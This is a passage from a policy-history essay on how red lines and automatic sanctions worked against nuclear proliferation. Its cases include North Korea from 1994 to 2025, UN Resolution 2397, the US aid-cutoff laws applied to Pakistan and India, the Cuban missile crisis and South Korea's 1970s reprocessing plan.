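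Estimates of what the freeze prevented are large but speculative. According to an Arms Control Association article, North Korea would otherwise have become able to reprocess 30 bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Thomas Hubbard, the American ambassador in Seoul, said in 2003 that it might have built as many as 100 warheads by then. Figures that high depend on the assumption that North Korea would have finished two much bigger reactors it was building in 1994. The spent fuel at Yongbyon, which sat untouched for eight years, is a more secure measure of what the freeze achieved.

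Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring centrifuges from Pakistan. South Korea's envoy to the North, Lim Dong-won, said that the Framework covered plutonium but not uranium. This was true of the freeze, but the Framework also committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both had renounced enrichment. The centrifuges therefore broke a promise, even if they were outside what inspectors checked. In the terms used earlier, the monitored line was incomplete because it did not cover enrichment.

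The Framework nearly collapsed in August 1998, when North Korea fired a missile over Japan. Opponents in Washington and Tokyo wanted to stop paying for the oil and the reactors. Perry, whom Clinton brought back to review the policy, considered the missile minor compared with losing the freeze. In 1999 he brought North Korea a new proposal that again combined benefits with pressure, and North Korea agreed to stop testing long-range missiles. The two governments were close to a wider missile deal when Clinton's term ended.

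### The same act in 2003

In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea with evidence of the centrifuges. The diplomats said North Korea admitted to having them, and the Bush administration then stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It did not give the usual three months' notice because it had nearly completed the notice period in 1993. Later that month, American satellites saw trucks apparently taking the fuel rods to the reprocessing plant, which Clinton had warned against.

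Nobody had declared a penalty for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows members to withdraw. The head of the IAEA gave North Korea "a matter of weeks" to back down before the Security Council took up the case. Ford, who handled non-proliferation at the State Department in the first Trump administration, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China then kept the Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test, more than three years later. He finds that the wider effort to deter other states from leaving has also produced almost nothing.

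Moving the fuel was different, because an American president had once been ready to risk war over it. President Bush had not repeated Clinton's warning, so he broke no promise of his own, but North Korea could see that the old line had lapsed. In March Bush sent bombers to Guam, within range of Yongbyon. Kaplan calls this a feeble threat, because North Korea had already moved the rods and the United States sent no ground or naval forces to meet a North Korean reply. The bombers returned home in May.

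North Korea's ability to retaliate had not changed enough to explain this. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea’s Withdrawal Condemned* reported in January 2003 that about 40 percent of South Korea's people and 60 percent of its economic infrastructure were within easy range of the North's artillery. That artillery had also been there in 1994. American intelligence believed North Korea might have one or two bombs made from plutonium separated before 1994, a possibility Clinton's advisers had also faced.

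Most of the changes were on the American and South Korean side. The United States was about to invade Iraq. A senior official quoted in Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003* did not want the matter to reach the Security Council too soon, in case its members had "too many problems at once". South Korea had just elected Roh Moo-hyun, who ruled out military action. Perry argued that the United States could not credibly threaten force without South Korea, which would suffer most of the retaliation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rising risks of nuclear N. Korea* adds that Washington lacked good intelligence about what North Korea was doing and where.

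The United States also made no offer. North Korea said it would reverse its steps if the United States resumed its side of the Framework and signed a non-aggression pledge. The State Department's spokesman replied that Washington would not "pay for this horse again". One former official told Kaplan that a White House memo justified the refusal to negotiate as a way to preserve "moral clarity".

There was a serious argument for this refusal. Richard Perle, a Pentagon adviser, said that the 1994 deal had been blackmail and that a blackmailer's price goes up. The hidden centrifuges were also a good reason to expect North Korea to cheat on another deal. But the refusal could work only if something else stopped North Korea from moving the fuel, and the administration had nothing else ready. Even Perry thought it quite possible that North Korea had already decided to build weapons and that no dialogue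 would stop it. He wanted to test this by talking, but when talks began in April, the fuel had been out of sight for months.

### Moving the line to export, then to testing

At those talks, in Beijing, the North Koreans told the Americans that they had nuclear weapons and had finished reprocessing the fuel. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology* records that they also threatened to transfer the weapons to other countries or "display them". Within two weeks the American aim had changed. In Dawn's *US to focus on halting export*, which relays a *New York Times* report, an official said Bush had told Australia's prime minister that the central worry was "not what they've got, but where it goes".

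The new line was much harder to police than the old one. In 1994 the plutonium was in one known place, inside heavy, radioactive fuel rods, and satellite images could show trucks taking them away. A bomb's worth of separated plutonium weighs only a few kilograms, and a smuggler could carry it across the Chinese border.

In February 2005 North Korea publicly declared that it had nuclear weapons, and again nobody punished it. That May, with signs that it was preparing a test, Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, said that if it went ahead "action would have to be taken". *US Is Warning North Koreans on Nuclear Test* (Sanger 2005) calls this the first time anyone in the administration had come close to drawing a red line. Bush's aides had avoided drawing one because they expected North Korea to treat it as a challenge and go right up to it. They may have been right, but North Korea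 had kept advancing without one.

Hadley named no penalty, and it is hard to see what he could have named. The United States had banned nearly all dealings with North Korea since the 1950s, so it had little trade left to cut off. Effective sanctions needed cooperation from China and South Korea, but both were expanding their trade with the North.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Hecker (2022), an American nuclear scientist who has visited Yongbyon, puts the yield at close to one kiloton, less than a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, so Hadley's warning did lead to a response of sorts. On the day of the test, Bush called any transfer of nuclear weapons or material a "grave threat" for which the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable. He later asked for measures to stop North Korea from exporting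 nuclear or missile technology, according to PBS's *President Bush Rules Out Military Attack on North Korea*.

Four months later North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon and declare its programmes. *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (Högklint, 2025) lists what it got during this round of diplomacy: $25 million in frozen funds, thousands of tons of oil, some sanctions relief and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Högklint concludes that the bomb let North Korea extract concessions. North Korea did disable parts of the Yongbyon plant in return before the deal broke down, but it was testing again by 2009.

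The red line on nuclear transfers held little better. In September 2007, just after Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build, reporters asked Bush about the two countries' nuclear cooperation. He said that stopping proliferation was as important as eliminating North Korea's own weapons. Jack Pritchard, his former envoy, thought stopping proliferation should matter more. In the Wilson Center's *NKIDP in the News*, Pritchard says Bush's answer amounted to having no red line left.

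### The intercontinental missile

North Korea tested three more devices between 2009 and early 2016, and its fifth in September 2016. On 1 January 2017 its leader, Kim Jong Un, said that preparations to test an intercontinental missile had reached their final stage. Donald Trump, then president-elect, replied on Twitter the next day that North Korea claimed to be close to a nuclear weapon capable of reaching parts of the United States, and added, "It won't happen!"

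This could have been a threat or a prediction, and it specified no response. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile on 4 July. On 3 September it tested a device of well over 100 kilotons, which it described as a hydrogen bomb. On 29 November it launched the larger Hwasong-15, which most analysts thought could reach any part of the United States, at least with a light warhead.

Even then, officials could argue about whether North Korea had done what Trump said it wouldn't. It had fired its missiles steeply upwards, so that they came down in nearby seas, and had not shown that a warhead would survive the descent from a full-range flight. In August, after two launches of intercontinental missiles, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, used this gap in the evidence when he defined the red line as a completed intercontinental missile armed with a nuclear warhead. By that definition,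 North Korea had not crossed it. Trump had meanwhile drawn another line by promising "fire and fury" if North Korea made any more threats, and within hours it threatened to fire missiles into the waters around Guam.

The United States responded to the missiles with three rounds of UN sanctions, all of which China and Russia supported. In April 2018 Kim announced a halt to nuclear and intercontinental missile tests, and in June he met Trump in Singapore, where Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. North Korea launched no intercontinental missile for more than four years. The pause was worth having, although North Korea already had the missile and kept producing bomb material during it.

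### Why each response became harder

| Milestone | Limit declared beforehand | Response | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing, 1994 | Clinton | Troops, a push for sanctions and an offer; North Korea stopped | None needed at once |
| Treaty withdrawal, 2003 | None with a penalty | Condemnation | None |
| Reprocessing, 2003 | Clinton's, which Bush did not renew | Bombers sent to Guam too late | Export of plutonium |
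| Nuclear test, 2006 | Hadley, with no stated penalty | UN sanctions, then concessions | Transfer of weapons or material |
| Intercontinental missile, 2017 | Trump, with no stated penalty | Heavier UN sanctions, then summits | Another long-range launch |

In 1994 an American president who ordered a strike on North Korea had to expect artillery fire on Seoul. By the 2010s he also had to consider that North Korea might put nuclear warheads on missiles that could reach South Korea, Japan and the American bases there. After 2017 he had to consider the danger to American cities too.

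A strike would also have achieved less after each milestone. In January 2003, Ashton Carter and Perry warned in *The Crisis Last Time*, in The New York Times, that once North Korea had extracted the plutonium, it could move it anywhere. The same winter, Hayes predicted in *Charging The Nuclear Red Line* that the United States would have "no military option to exercise" unless it began talks at once. The longer the Yongbyon plants ran, the more radioactive material a strike could scatter. In 2010 North Korea revealed an enrichment plant, a type of facility that is easier to hide than a reactor. Its newer missiles burn solid fuel and travel on mobile launchers, which leaves less time to find them before launch.

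The earlier salami-slicing example had ten steps that each caused 10 units of harm, and a response that caused 30. Suppose that each step also adds 10 to the harm caused by responding. After three steps, a response causes 60 units of harm and prevents 70. After four, it causes 70 and prevents 60. A response is therefore worthwhile only before the fourth step, even for a government that foresees all ten and is certain its response will work.

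North Korea may not fit this pattern so neatly, because Ford argues that conventional artillery and chemical weapons had already protected it from invasion for decades. If so, the bomb added little. But deterring an unprovoked invasion is easier than deterring a limited strike on one site, and in 1994 Perry and Carter were prepared to risk artillery retaliation. The growing danger of a strike does not explain why Bush let the line lapse in 2003, when Iraq, Seoul and the refusal to bargain mattered more. It does explain why later presidents could not simply go back and enforce it. John McCain warned that January that in a few years North Korea would have options it did not yet have, and he wanted to keep military strikes available as a last resort.

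### Resolution 2397 and the vetoes of 2022

After the Hwasong-15 launch, the Security Council tried to settle its next response in advance. Resolution 2397, which it adopted unanimously on 22 December 2017, limited North Korea to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum and 4 million barrels of crude oil a year. In the resolution, the Council also declared that it "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum" if North Korea carried out another nuclear test or intercontinental launch.

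Like the Syria resolution of 2013, that clause required the Council to vote again before anything happened, although it reads like an automatic trigger. It specified neither a reduced petroleum limit nor a deadline. It addressed only the Council itself, and the UN Charter does not oblige a permanent member that supported a promise to act to vote for the action later. The drafters could have copied Iran's snapback, which a veto could not block, by stating that the petroleum limit would fall to a set figure thirty days after a launch unless the Council decided otherwise. China and Russia might well have refused to vote for that.

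The Council had acted on softer promises of this kind before. In January 2013 it said it would take "significant action" after another launch or nuclear test. North Korea tested a device in February, and the Council imposed new sanctions in March. The 2017 wording was firmer, but by 2022 the permanent members no longer agreed.

North Korea resumed launching intercontinental missiles on 24 March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States proposed that the UN Security Council cut the annual limits on North Korea's oil imports by a quarter, to 375,000 barrels of refined petroleum and 3 million of crude. On 25 May North Korea fired three more missiles, one of them probably intercontinental. The next day thirteen Council members voted for the American draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. The Council had never before split publicly over sanctions on North Korea.

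China and Russia did not deny the launches. They argued that more sanctions would not work and would harm ordinary people, and that the United States had ignored North Korea's years of restraint. The last point had some basis, because the same paragraph of Resolution 2397 said the Council was prepared to suspend or lift measures if North Korea complied. China and Russia had proposed lifting some in 2019, and Washington refused. But North Korea was far from complying, since it had never stopped making bomb material or launching shorter-range missiles. Whatever the merits of their argument, both governments had voted for a sentence that said what the Council would do in response to such launches.

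### What the sanctions achieved

The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 hurt North Korea's economy. They banned its main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and its export earnings fell by more than 80 percent in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that the economy shrank by about 4 percent that year. When Kim met Trump again in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the Council lifted most of these measures. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon, and the meeting ended without a deal. The sanctions made North Korea willing to bargain over part of its programme but never brought it close to giving up its weapons.

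Enforcement then weakened. UN experts repeatedly reported that tankers were delivering far more fuel than the limit allowed, often by transferring it between ships at sea. North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency worth billions of dollars. From 2023 Russia bought North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, and in 2024 North Korea sent troops as well.

In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that documented such breaches, while China abstained. The panel ended on 30 April. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN mandate. The sanctions have no expiry date, so any permanent member of the Security Council can block their removal, just as China and Russia can block new ones.

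The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. Such estimates are uncertain because IAEA inspectors have not been in the country since 2009. In October 2025, North Korea paraded a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20.

American policy has become harder to describe as a red line. In 2025 Trump more than once called North Korea a nuclear power, while his officials said the aim was still complete denuclearisation. That September, Kim said he would talk only if Washington dropped its demand that he disarm. Trump offered to meet him during a trip to Asia in October, but no meeting took place. The attacks on Iran are unlikely to have made disarming look safer to Kim.

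North Korea now declares its own red lines. A law it adopted in September 2022 requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces.

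## Automatic penalties in law: Pakistan and India

Resolution 2397 left the Security Council free to do nothing after a North Korean launch, because its members had to vote again to impose any new penalty. A national law can instead make the penalty mandatory. The United States Congress tried this from 1976 onwards, with laws that required the president to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a nuclear weapon.

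The salami-slicing example shows why automatic penalties are attractive. Each step did the declarer 10 units of harm and responding would have done 30, so a short-sighted government let every step pass. Suppose a law adds 25 units of harm for ignoring a step, because courts and legislators will punish a leader who breaks it. Ignoring a step now does 35 units of harm, so the leader responds to the first one. But if the law also allows a waiver, and signing it does only 5 units of harm, the leader will sign and accept a total of 15. The penalty therefore works only if the law leaves no easier alternative to responding.

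### What the three laws required

The main laws carry the names of three senators, Stuart Symington, John Glenn and Larry Pressler.

| Law | Condition | Penalty | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington, 1976 | A country trades in enrichment equipment without full international safeguards | No economic or military aid | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests, and that he has reliable assurances the country will not develop nuclear weapons |
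| Glenn, 1977, as rewritten in 1994 | A country outside the five recognised nuclear powers tests a nuclear device | No aid, arms sales, government credit or American bank loans to its government | A delay of up to 30 days while Congress is sitting; a waiver only if Congress votes to allow it |
| Pressler, 1985 | The president fails to certify each year that Pakistan has no nuclear device and that aid will significantly reduce the risk of its having one | No military aid and almost no economic aid to Pakistan | None |

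Under all three, the president judged whether a country had met the condition, and a cut-off would disrupt his own foreign policy.

The laws differed in what happened if the president did nothing. Under the Symington and Glenn amendments, aid continued until he made a formal finding, while under the Pressler amendment it stopped unless he signed a statement. The snapback provision in the Iran deal later reversed the default in the same way.

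The Glenn amendment also contained no procedure for ending the penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. A country cannot undo a nuclear test, so the law might deter one, but it set out nothing a country could do after a test to have the penalties lifted.

### A waiver for Pakistan

In 1979 President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment, after the United States discovered that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The law at first worked as Congress intended.

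Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States came to need Pakistan as the route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. The ordinary waiver required President Reagan to certify reliable assurances that Pakistan would not develop nuclear weapons. In December 1981, Congress created an easier one, which let the president exempt Pakistan if he thought this was in the national interest, as Pressler recounts in his book *Neighbours in Arms*. Aid would still stop if Pakistan tested a weapon.

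In 1982 Reagan set red lines of his own, warning Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that aid would end if Pakistan took steps such as assembling or testing a nuclear device. That July he sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with what Walters called "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's secret purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia denied it. Walters reported that Zia either did not know about it or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", as quoted by Dawn.

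The 5 percent enrichment limit came two years later. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, published the documents behind it. In the summer of 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich above 5 percent. American officials wanted this in writing, with a warning attached, but could not agree on the warning. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to threaten an end to aid. The Pentagon preferred to say that a breach would have "the gravest impact". Adelman objected that vaguer wording might lead Zia to expect aid even if he began to stockpile weapons.

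Reagan wrote in his letter of 12 September that enrichment above 5 percent would have "the same implications for our security program and relationship" as the acts he had already warned against. He did not say that aid would end. Zia replied in November, congratulating Reagan on his re-election and denying that Pakistan meant to build a bomb, but he did not mention the 5 percent level.

The officials responsible for the limit were not sure what it was. A White House memo that month gave it as 3 percent. Michael Armacost, the under secretary of state for political affairs, thought Zia's earlier promise was good enough, and a White House colleague tried to change his mind. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

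No law contained the 5 percent enrichment limit, so Pakistan faced no automatic penalty for exceeding it. In August 1987 Armacost told Zia that, according to American information, Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent. Zia laughed this off, then said that the United States "will have to accept my word". The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) includes the record of their meeting.

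### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

By then the Pressler amendment, passed in August 1985, required Reagan to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. An earlier, stricter draft by Senators Alan Cranston and Glenn would have required him to certify that Pakistan was not developing one.

Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* argues that this wording favoured continued aid, because one of the two statements was a matter of fact and the other a matter of judgement. A senator who defended the law in the Congressional Record ten years later recalled that it was meant to use aid to keep Pakistan from going nuclear, and to avoid condoning a bomb if that failed. The two accounts are compatible, because Congress could threaten to cut off aid over a bomb while leaving Pakistan free to take nearly every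 step towards building one.

On 27 October 1986, Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Within days, a newspaper story, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, revealed that intelligence reports trusted inside the administration described dramatic recent progress towards a weapon.

More damning evidence came in July 1987, when American agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national who was trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in bombs, and a special steel for centrifuges. His arrest made another law relevant, the Solarz amendment of 1985, which required the United States to cut off aid to a government that tried to smuggle bomb-making goods out of the country. State Department lawyers suggested that the president could wait for the trial before deciding whether the law applied. The amendment's sponsor, Representative Stephen Solarz, replied that Congress had meant the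 president to act as soon as the evidence made an offence more likely than not. Adelman feared that the lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the amendment.

For a few weeks the law did stop aid without anyone deciding to stop it. The Symington exemption expired on 30 September 1987, and deliveries were not due to restart until December. Adelman asked Reagan to delay the next certification and use the gap to press Pakistan on enrichment. Instead, on 17 December, Reagan informed Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. The same day a jury found Pervez guilty on five counts. Twelve days later the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that Pakistan's purchasing network could not exist without government "approval, protection, and funding". In January Reagan found that the Solarz amendment applied, and waived it.

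Reagan's statement about possession may still have been accurate, since the declassified papers describe a country making bomb material and trying to buy parts, which falls short of having a bomb. His claim to Congress that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb is harder to defend, because Pakistan had enriched uranium past 90 percent while receiving that aid.

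There was a case for keeping the aid, because CIA analysts expected in 1985 that Zia would respond to a cut-off by doing less for the Afghan resistance and more on nuclear weapons. Representative James Leach suggested cutting only part of the aid, complaining that the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He was probably right. A president who would never end the whole programme during the Afghan war might have withheld some aircraft, as Adelman's deputy, Norman Wulf, proposed that December.

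### The cut-off of 1990

In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that he could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Aid stopped under the Pressler amendment, without a vote in Congress.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Sad March of the Bomb*, some American officials now believed that Pakistan had developed an untested device earlier that year. The United States also needed Pakistan much less after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989.

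The Soviet withdrawal alone did not stop the certifications. Eight months after it, Bush (1989), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, certified in one sentence that Pakistan had no nuclear device and that aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Officials later admitted knowing at the time that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. New intelligence alone might not have stopped the certifications either, judging by how the White House treated the evidence of 1987. Wulf had foreseen the combined effect, warning in December 1987 that without real nuclear restraint from Pakistan, the United States was unlikely to sustain the relationship once the Afghan war was over.

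The penalty was heavy and included blocking the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had bought. It did not make Pakistan give up its programme, and in 1995 Congress exempted most economic aid. Pakistan did hold back from testing, which throughout the 1980s was the one act that would have ended aid. The threat may have helped, but Pakistan also had less reason to test before India did.

### The tests of 1998

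India announced nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. President Clinton imposed the Glenn amendment's penalties on each country two days after its first test. No president had used this part of the law before. Clinton could hardly avoid imposing the penalties, because both governments had publicly announced their tests and the law did not let him waive the penalties on his own. He could have delayed them for 30 days of the congressional session, but chose not to.

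The penalties took effect quickly, but Congress soon began to narrow them, as Robert Hathaway describes in the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat, and American farmers would miss an auction there in mid-July without government export credit. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credit. Clinton signed the exemption on 14 July, two months after the penalties on India took effect and the day before bids closed on 365,000 tonnes of wheat.

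Glenn had threatened a filibuster to keep a broader waiver out of the wheat bill. The Senate passed that waiver separately a few days later, while he was away training for a space shuttle flight. It became law in October 1998 and let the president suspend most of the economic penalties for a year. In October 1999 Congress let the president waive all of them indefinitely, along with the Symington and Pressler penalties. Pakistan's army had overthrown the elected government the day before the House voted, and only one member of Congress questioned the change on the floor.

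Like farmers, American companies interested in India's growing market wanted relief, and by mid-1999 more than a quarter of the House had joined a caucus that promoted relations with India. When Congress wrote the law, few American farmers or exporters had reason to oppose it, because their losses were hypothetical until the tests triggered the penalties.

The administration also softened a penalty without waiting for Congress. The law required the government to oppose international loans to the two countries. In July 1998 officials said that they would abstain if the International Monetary Fund voted on a loan to Pakistan, and that abstaining satisfied the law.

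On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear penalties on India and Pakistan. The United States was about to fight in Afghanistan and needed Pakistan's help, as it had twenty years earlier. The attacks mattered less to the waiver for India, because the administration had been reviewing the penalties since August, mainly to ease those on India. Some other restrictions on Pakistan remained, including one triggered by the 1999 coup.

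The United States kept some leverage. Clinton justified the first waivers by pointing to promises from India and Pakistan about further testing, and the 1999 law makes any waiver lapse if the country tests again. Neither country has done so, though both may have had enough other reasons not to.

### Where discretion comes back

In each case the president or Congress regained the freedom not to impose penalties, but at a different stage. Carter made an honest finding about Kahuta, so Reagan needed an exemption from the penalties that followed. The Pressler amendment allowed no waiver, so the argument shifted to whether Reagan could truthfully say that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. After a public nuclear test, Clinton could neither waive the penalties nor deny that the test had happened, and Congress changed the law.

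Drafters can make the first two kinds of escape harder. They can choose a conspicuous act as the threshold, let someone who does not depend on the target's help decide whether it was crossed, or require a vote for every waiver. They cannot stop a later legislature from repealing the law, but repeal takes time and happens in public, which is some protection. Without the Glenn amendment, Clinton could have spent May 1998 deciding whether to impose any penalties.

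Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. The law worked fastest on nuclear tests, which were the easiest act to detect, but by the time India and Pakistan tested, both could already make nuclear weapons. Enrichment came early enough for a penalty to matter, but the president had the most room to ignore it.

### States that never started

Pakistan and India are a biased sample, because the threat of penalties failed to stop them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the successes are hard to see because leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they begin a weapons programme. Those whose countries depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose, so they don't begin. The programmes that go ahead belong mostly to governments that sanctions can't hurt enough to deter.

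If ten governments wanted a nuclear bomb and seven of them depended on the United States, a credible threat of sanctions would keep those seven from starting. The other three would go ahead, suffer sanctions and carry on. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show three failures in three cases and leave out the seven governments that the threat deterred.

Miller tested the idea on the global record from 1950 to 2000 and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which both dropped weapons work under American pressure. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, sanctions had deterred states from starting weapons programmes but had not stopped those already under way. He later concluded, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), that countries with nuclear power stations are no more likely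 than others to seek weapons, partly because sanctions could do them more damage. Reviewing his book on the subject for ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence".

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the laws alone. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American military protection as well as American trade, and they would have feared losing that protection more than losing credit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in those years. Other governments could see how easily Pakistan kept its aid in the 1980s, which should have made the threat less credible. But few of them could expect to become as useful to Washington as Pakistan was during the Afghan war, and those that couldn't had good reason to take the laws seriously.

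Miller has since become more worried that states doubt restraint will spare them from sanctions. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS, he argues that this problem followed an earlier difficulty in getting states to believe in the penalties at all. Iraq remained under sanctions after it had dismantled its weapons programmes, and the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was keeping to the 2015 deal. He wants Congress to have a say when the United States makes such deals, so that it is less likely to undo them later, and relief to come promptly once a state complies.

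## Thresholds that were enforced

In 1992 the United States threatened Algeria with sanctions over a reactor that Algeria was building in secret. According to Robinson and colleagues, the threat did much to persuade Algeria to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections. Few people remember the episode, because Algeria never built a bomb and the United States did not have to impose the sanctions.

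### Lines that nobody crossed

Red lines that work attract little notice, so a list of crossed lines overstates how often threats fail. Suppose governments declare twenty red lines, and targets cross five of them, four without punishment. The list of crossed lines shows four failures in five. Counting all twenty doesn't give the true success rate either, because some of the other fifteen targets may never have wanted to cross. The share of targets deterred could be anywhere from zero, if threats held back none of the fifteen, to three in four, if threats held back all of them.

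Several kinds of evidence can narrow that range. Researchers can count threats instead of punishments, so that a target that gives in early counts as a success. They can compare governments that had much to lose with governments that had little, as Miller did for sanctions. They can also read both sides' secret files, since the press seldom reports private threats that work, and the target's papers may show why it stopped.

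Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, also check whether the target of a nuclear threat expected it. A government that expects a threat when it enters a dispute has usually decided to accept the risk, so its refusal to yield is weak evidence that such threats fail. A threat that surprises the target is a better test of whether they work.

### Eleven lines in the Cuban missile crisis

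The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is one of the few cases in which historians can read both sides' secret files. Altman tested his theory of red lines on the crisis in 2015 and later examined eleven of its red lines, using White House tapes and minutes, Soviet leadership records, and diplomats' cables. The table shows what happened to five of the main limits.

| Limit | Crossed? | What followed |
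|---|---|---|
| No offensive missiles in Cuba (Kennedy, 4 September) | Yes | A naval blockade, preparations to invade, and a bargain that removed the missiles |
| No organised Soviet combat force in Cuba (Kennedy, 4 September) | Yes, by about 41,000 troops | No punishment; most of the troops left later |
| No attack on Cuba (Soviet government, 11 September) | No | Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike |
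| No more offensive weapons shipped to Cuba (Kennedy, 22 October) | No | Ships carrying missiles turned back |
| No nuclear missile fired from Cuba (Kennedy, 22 October) | No | None needed |

President Kennedy's September warning came too late to deter the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had approved the deployment of missiles in Cuba months earlier. After American spy planes photographed the missiles, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that he didn't care about them. He now had to compel Khrushchev to remove them.

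On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. It was one of three moments in the crisis when American officials feared war, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017). Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the launch site, but Kennedy did not order the strike. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American forces would return any further fire, and pressed for an answer on the missiles by the next day. If the Soviets removed them, he offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

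Altman's first finding concerns the period just after a crossing, when the target doesn't know whether the declarer will retaliate and may fear the worst. He calls this a "window of credibility". The declarer can offer to forgo retaliation, which it may not have wanted anyway, in return for a concession. The offer loses value as time passes without retaliation. In the river example, the president should telephone her neighbour on the night the water passes 100 metres, when he half expects his electricity to go off, rather than three weeks later.

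It is hard to tell how much the shooting-down contributed to the Soviet retreat. Khrushchev's son wrote that it alarmed his father, but Khrushchev gave it less weight in his memoirs. American forces were also ready to invade, and the withdrawal of the missiles from Turkey was a real concession. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) finds that historians who once described an American victory now see "a dangerous draw". Fear of nuclear war may also have made both leaders more willing to bargain than governments in a smaller dispute would be. The Syrian deal of September 2013 fits the idea, though, since Assad offered up his declared chemicals while American destroyers waited off his coast.

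Kennedy's September statement made clear demands but kept the consequences vague, a combination Altman also found in the crisis. It listed what the Soviet Union must not put in Cuba and warned only that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise", which left Kennedy free to choose a blockade. Altman thinks a clear demand matters most where no natural landmark makes the limit obvious.

Kennedy said precisely how the United States would respond if any nuclear missile were fired from Cuba. It would treat the launch as a Soviet attack and retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. He could expect Khrushchev to believe this threat.

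### South Korea's reprocessing plant

The United States could put pressure on its allies without risking war. South Korea's ruler, General Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons project in the early 1970s, after President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017) collects American documents on how the United States responded. By late 1974 American officials knew that Park was negotiating to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. In a year of uninterrupted work, the plant could produce about 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

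The plant made a good threshold. South Korea needed a foreign supplier, so the purchase was hard to hide. American intelligence agencies thought a weapon could still be up to ten years away. Washington also didn't have to prove what Park intended. When a South Korean official offered to admit American inspectors, Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied that the main worry was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, rather than the quality of the safeguards.

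The United States secured the suppliers' cooperation before it asked South Korea to cancel the plant. France said it would not object if the French company recovered its costs. Canada was selling South Korea a reactor and had used the sale to press Park to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he did in April 1975. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, made the request in late summer.

South Korea refused in September and in October. Its acting foreign minister complained that Japan was doing the same thing without even having ratified the treaty. Sneider replied that Japan did not share a border with North Korea. The South Korean ambassador in Washington was less firm and conceded that cancellation "might be necessary" if the Americans insisted.

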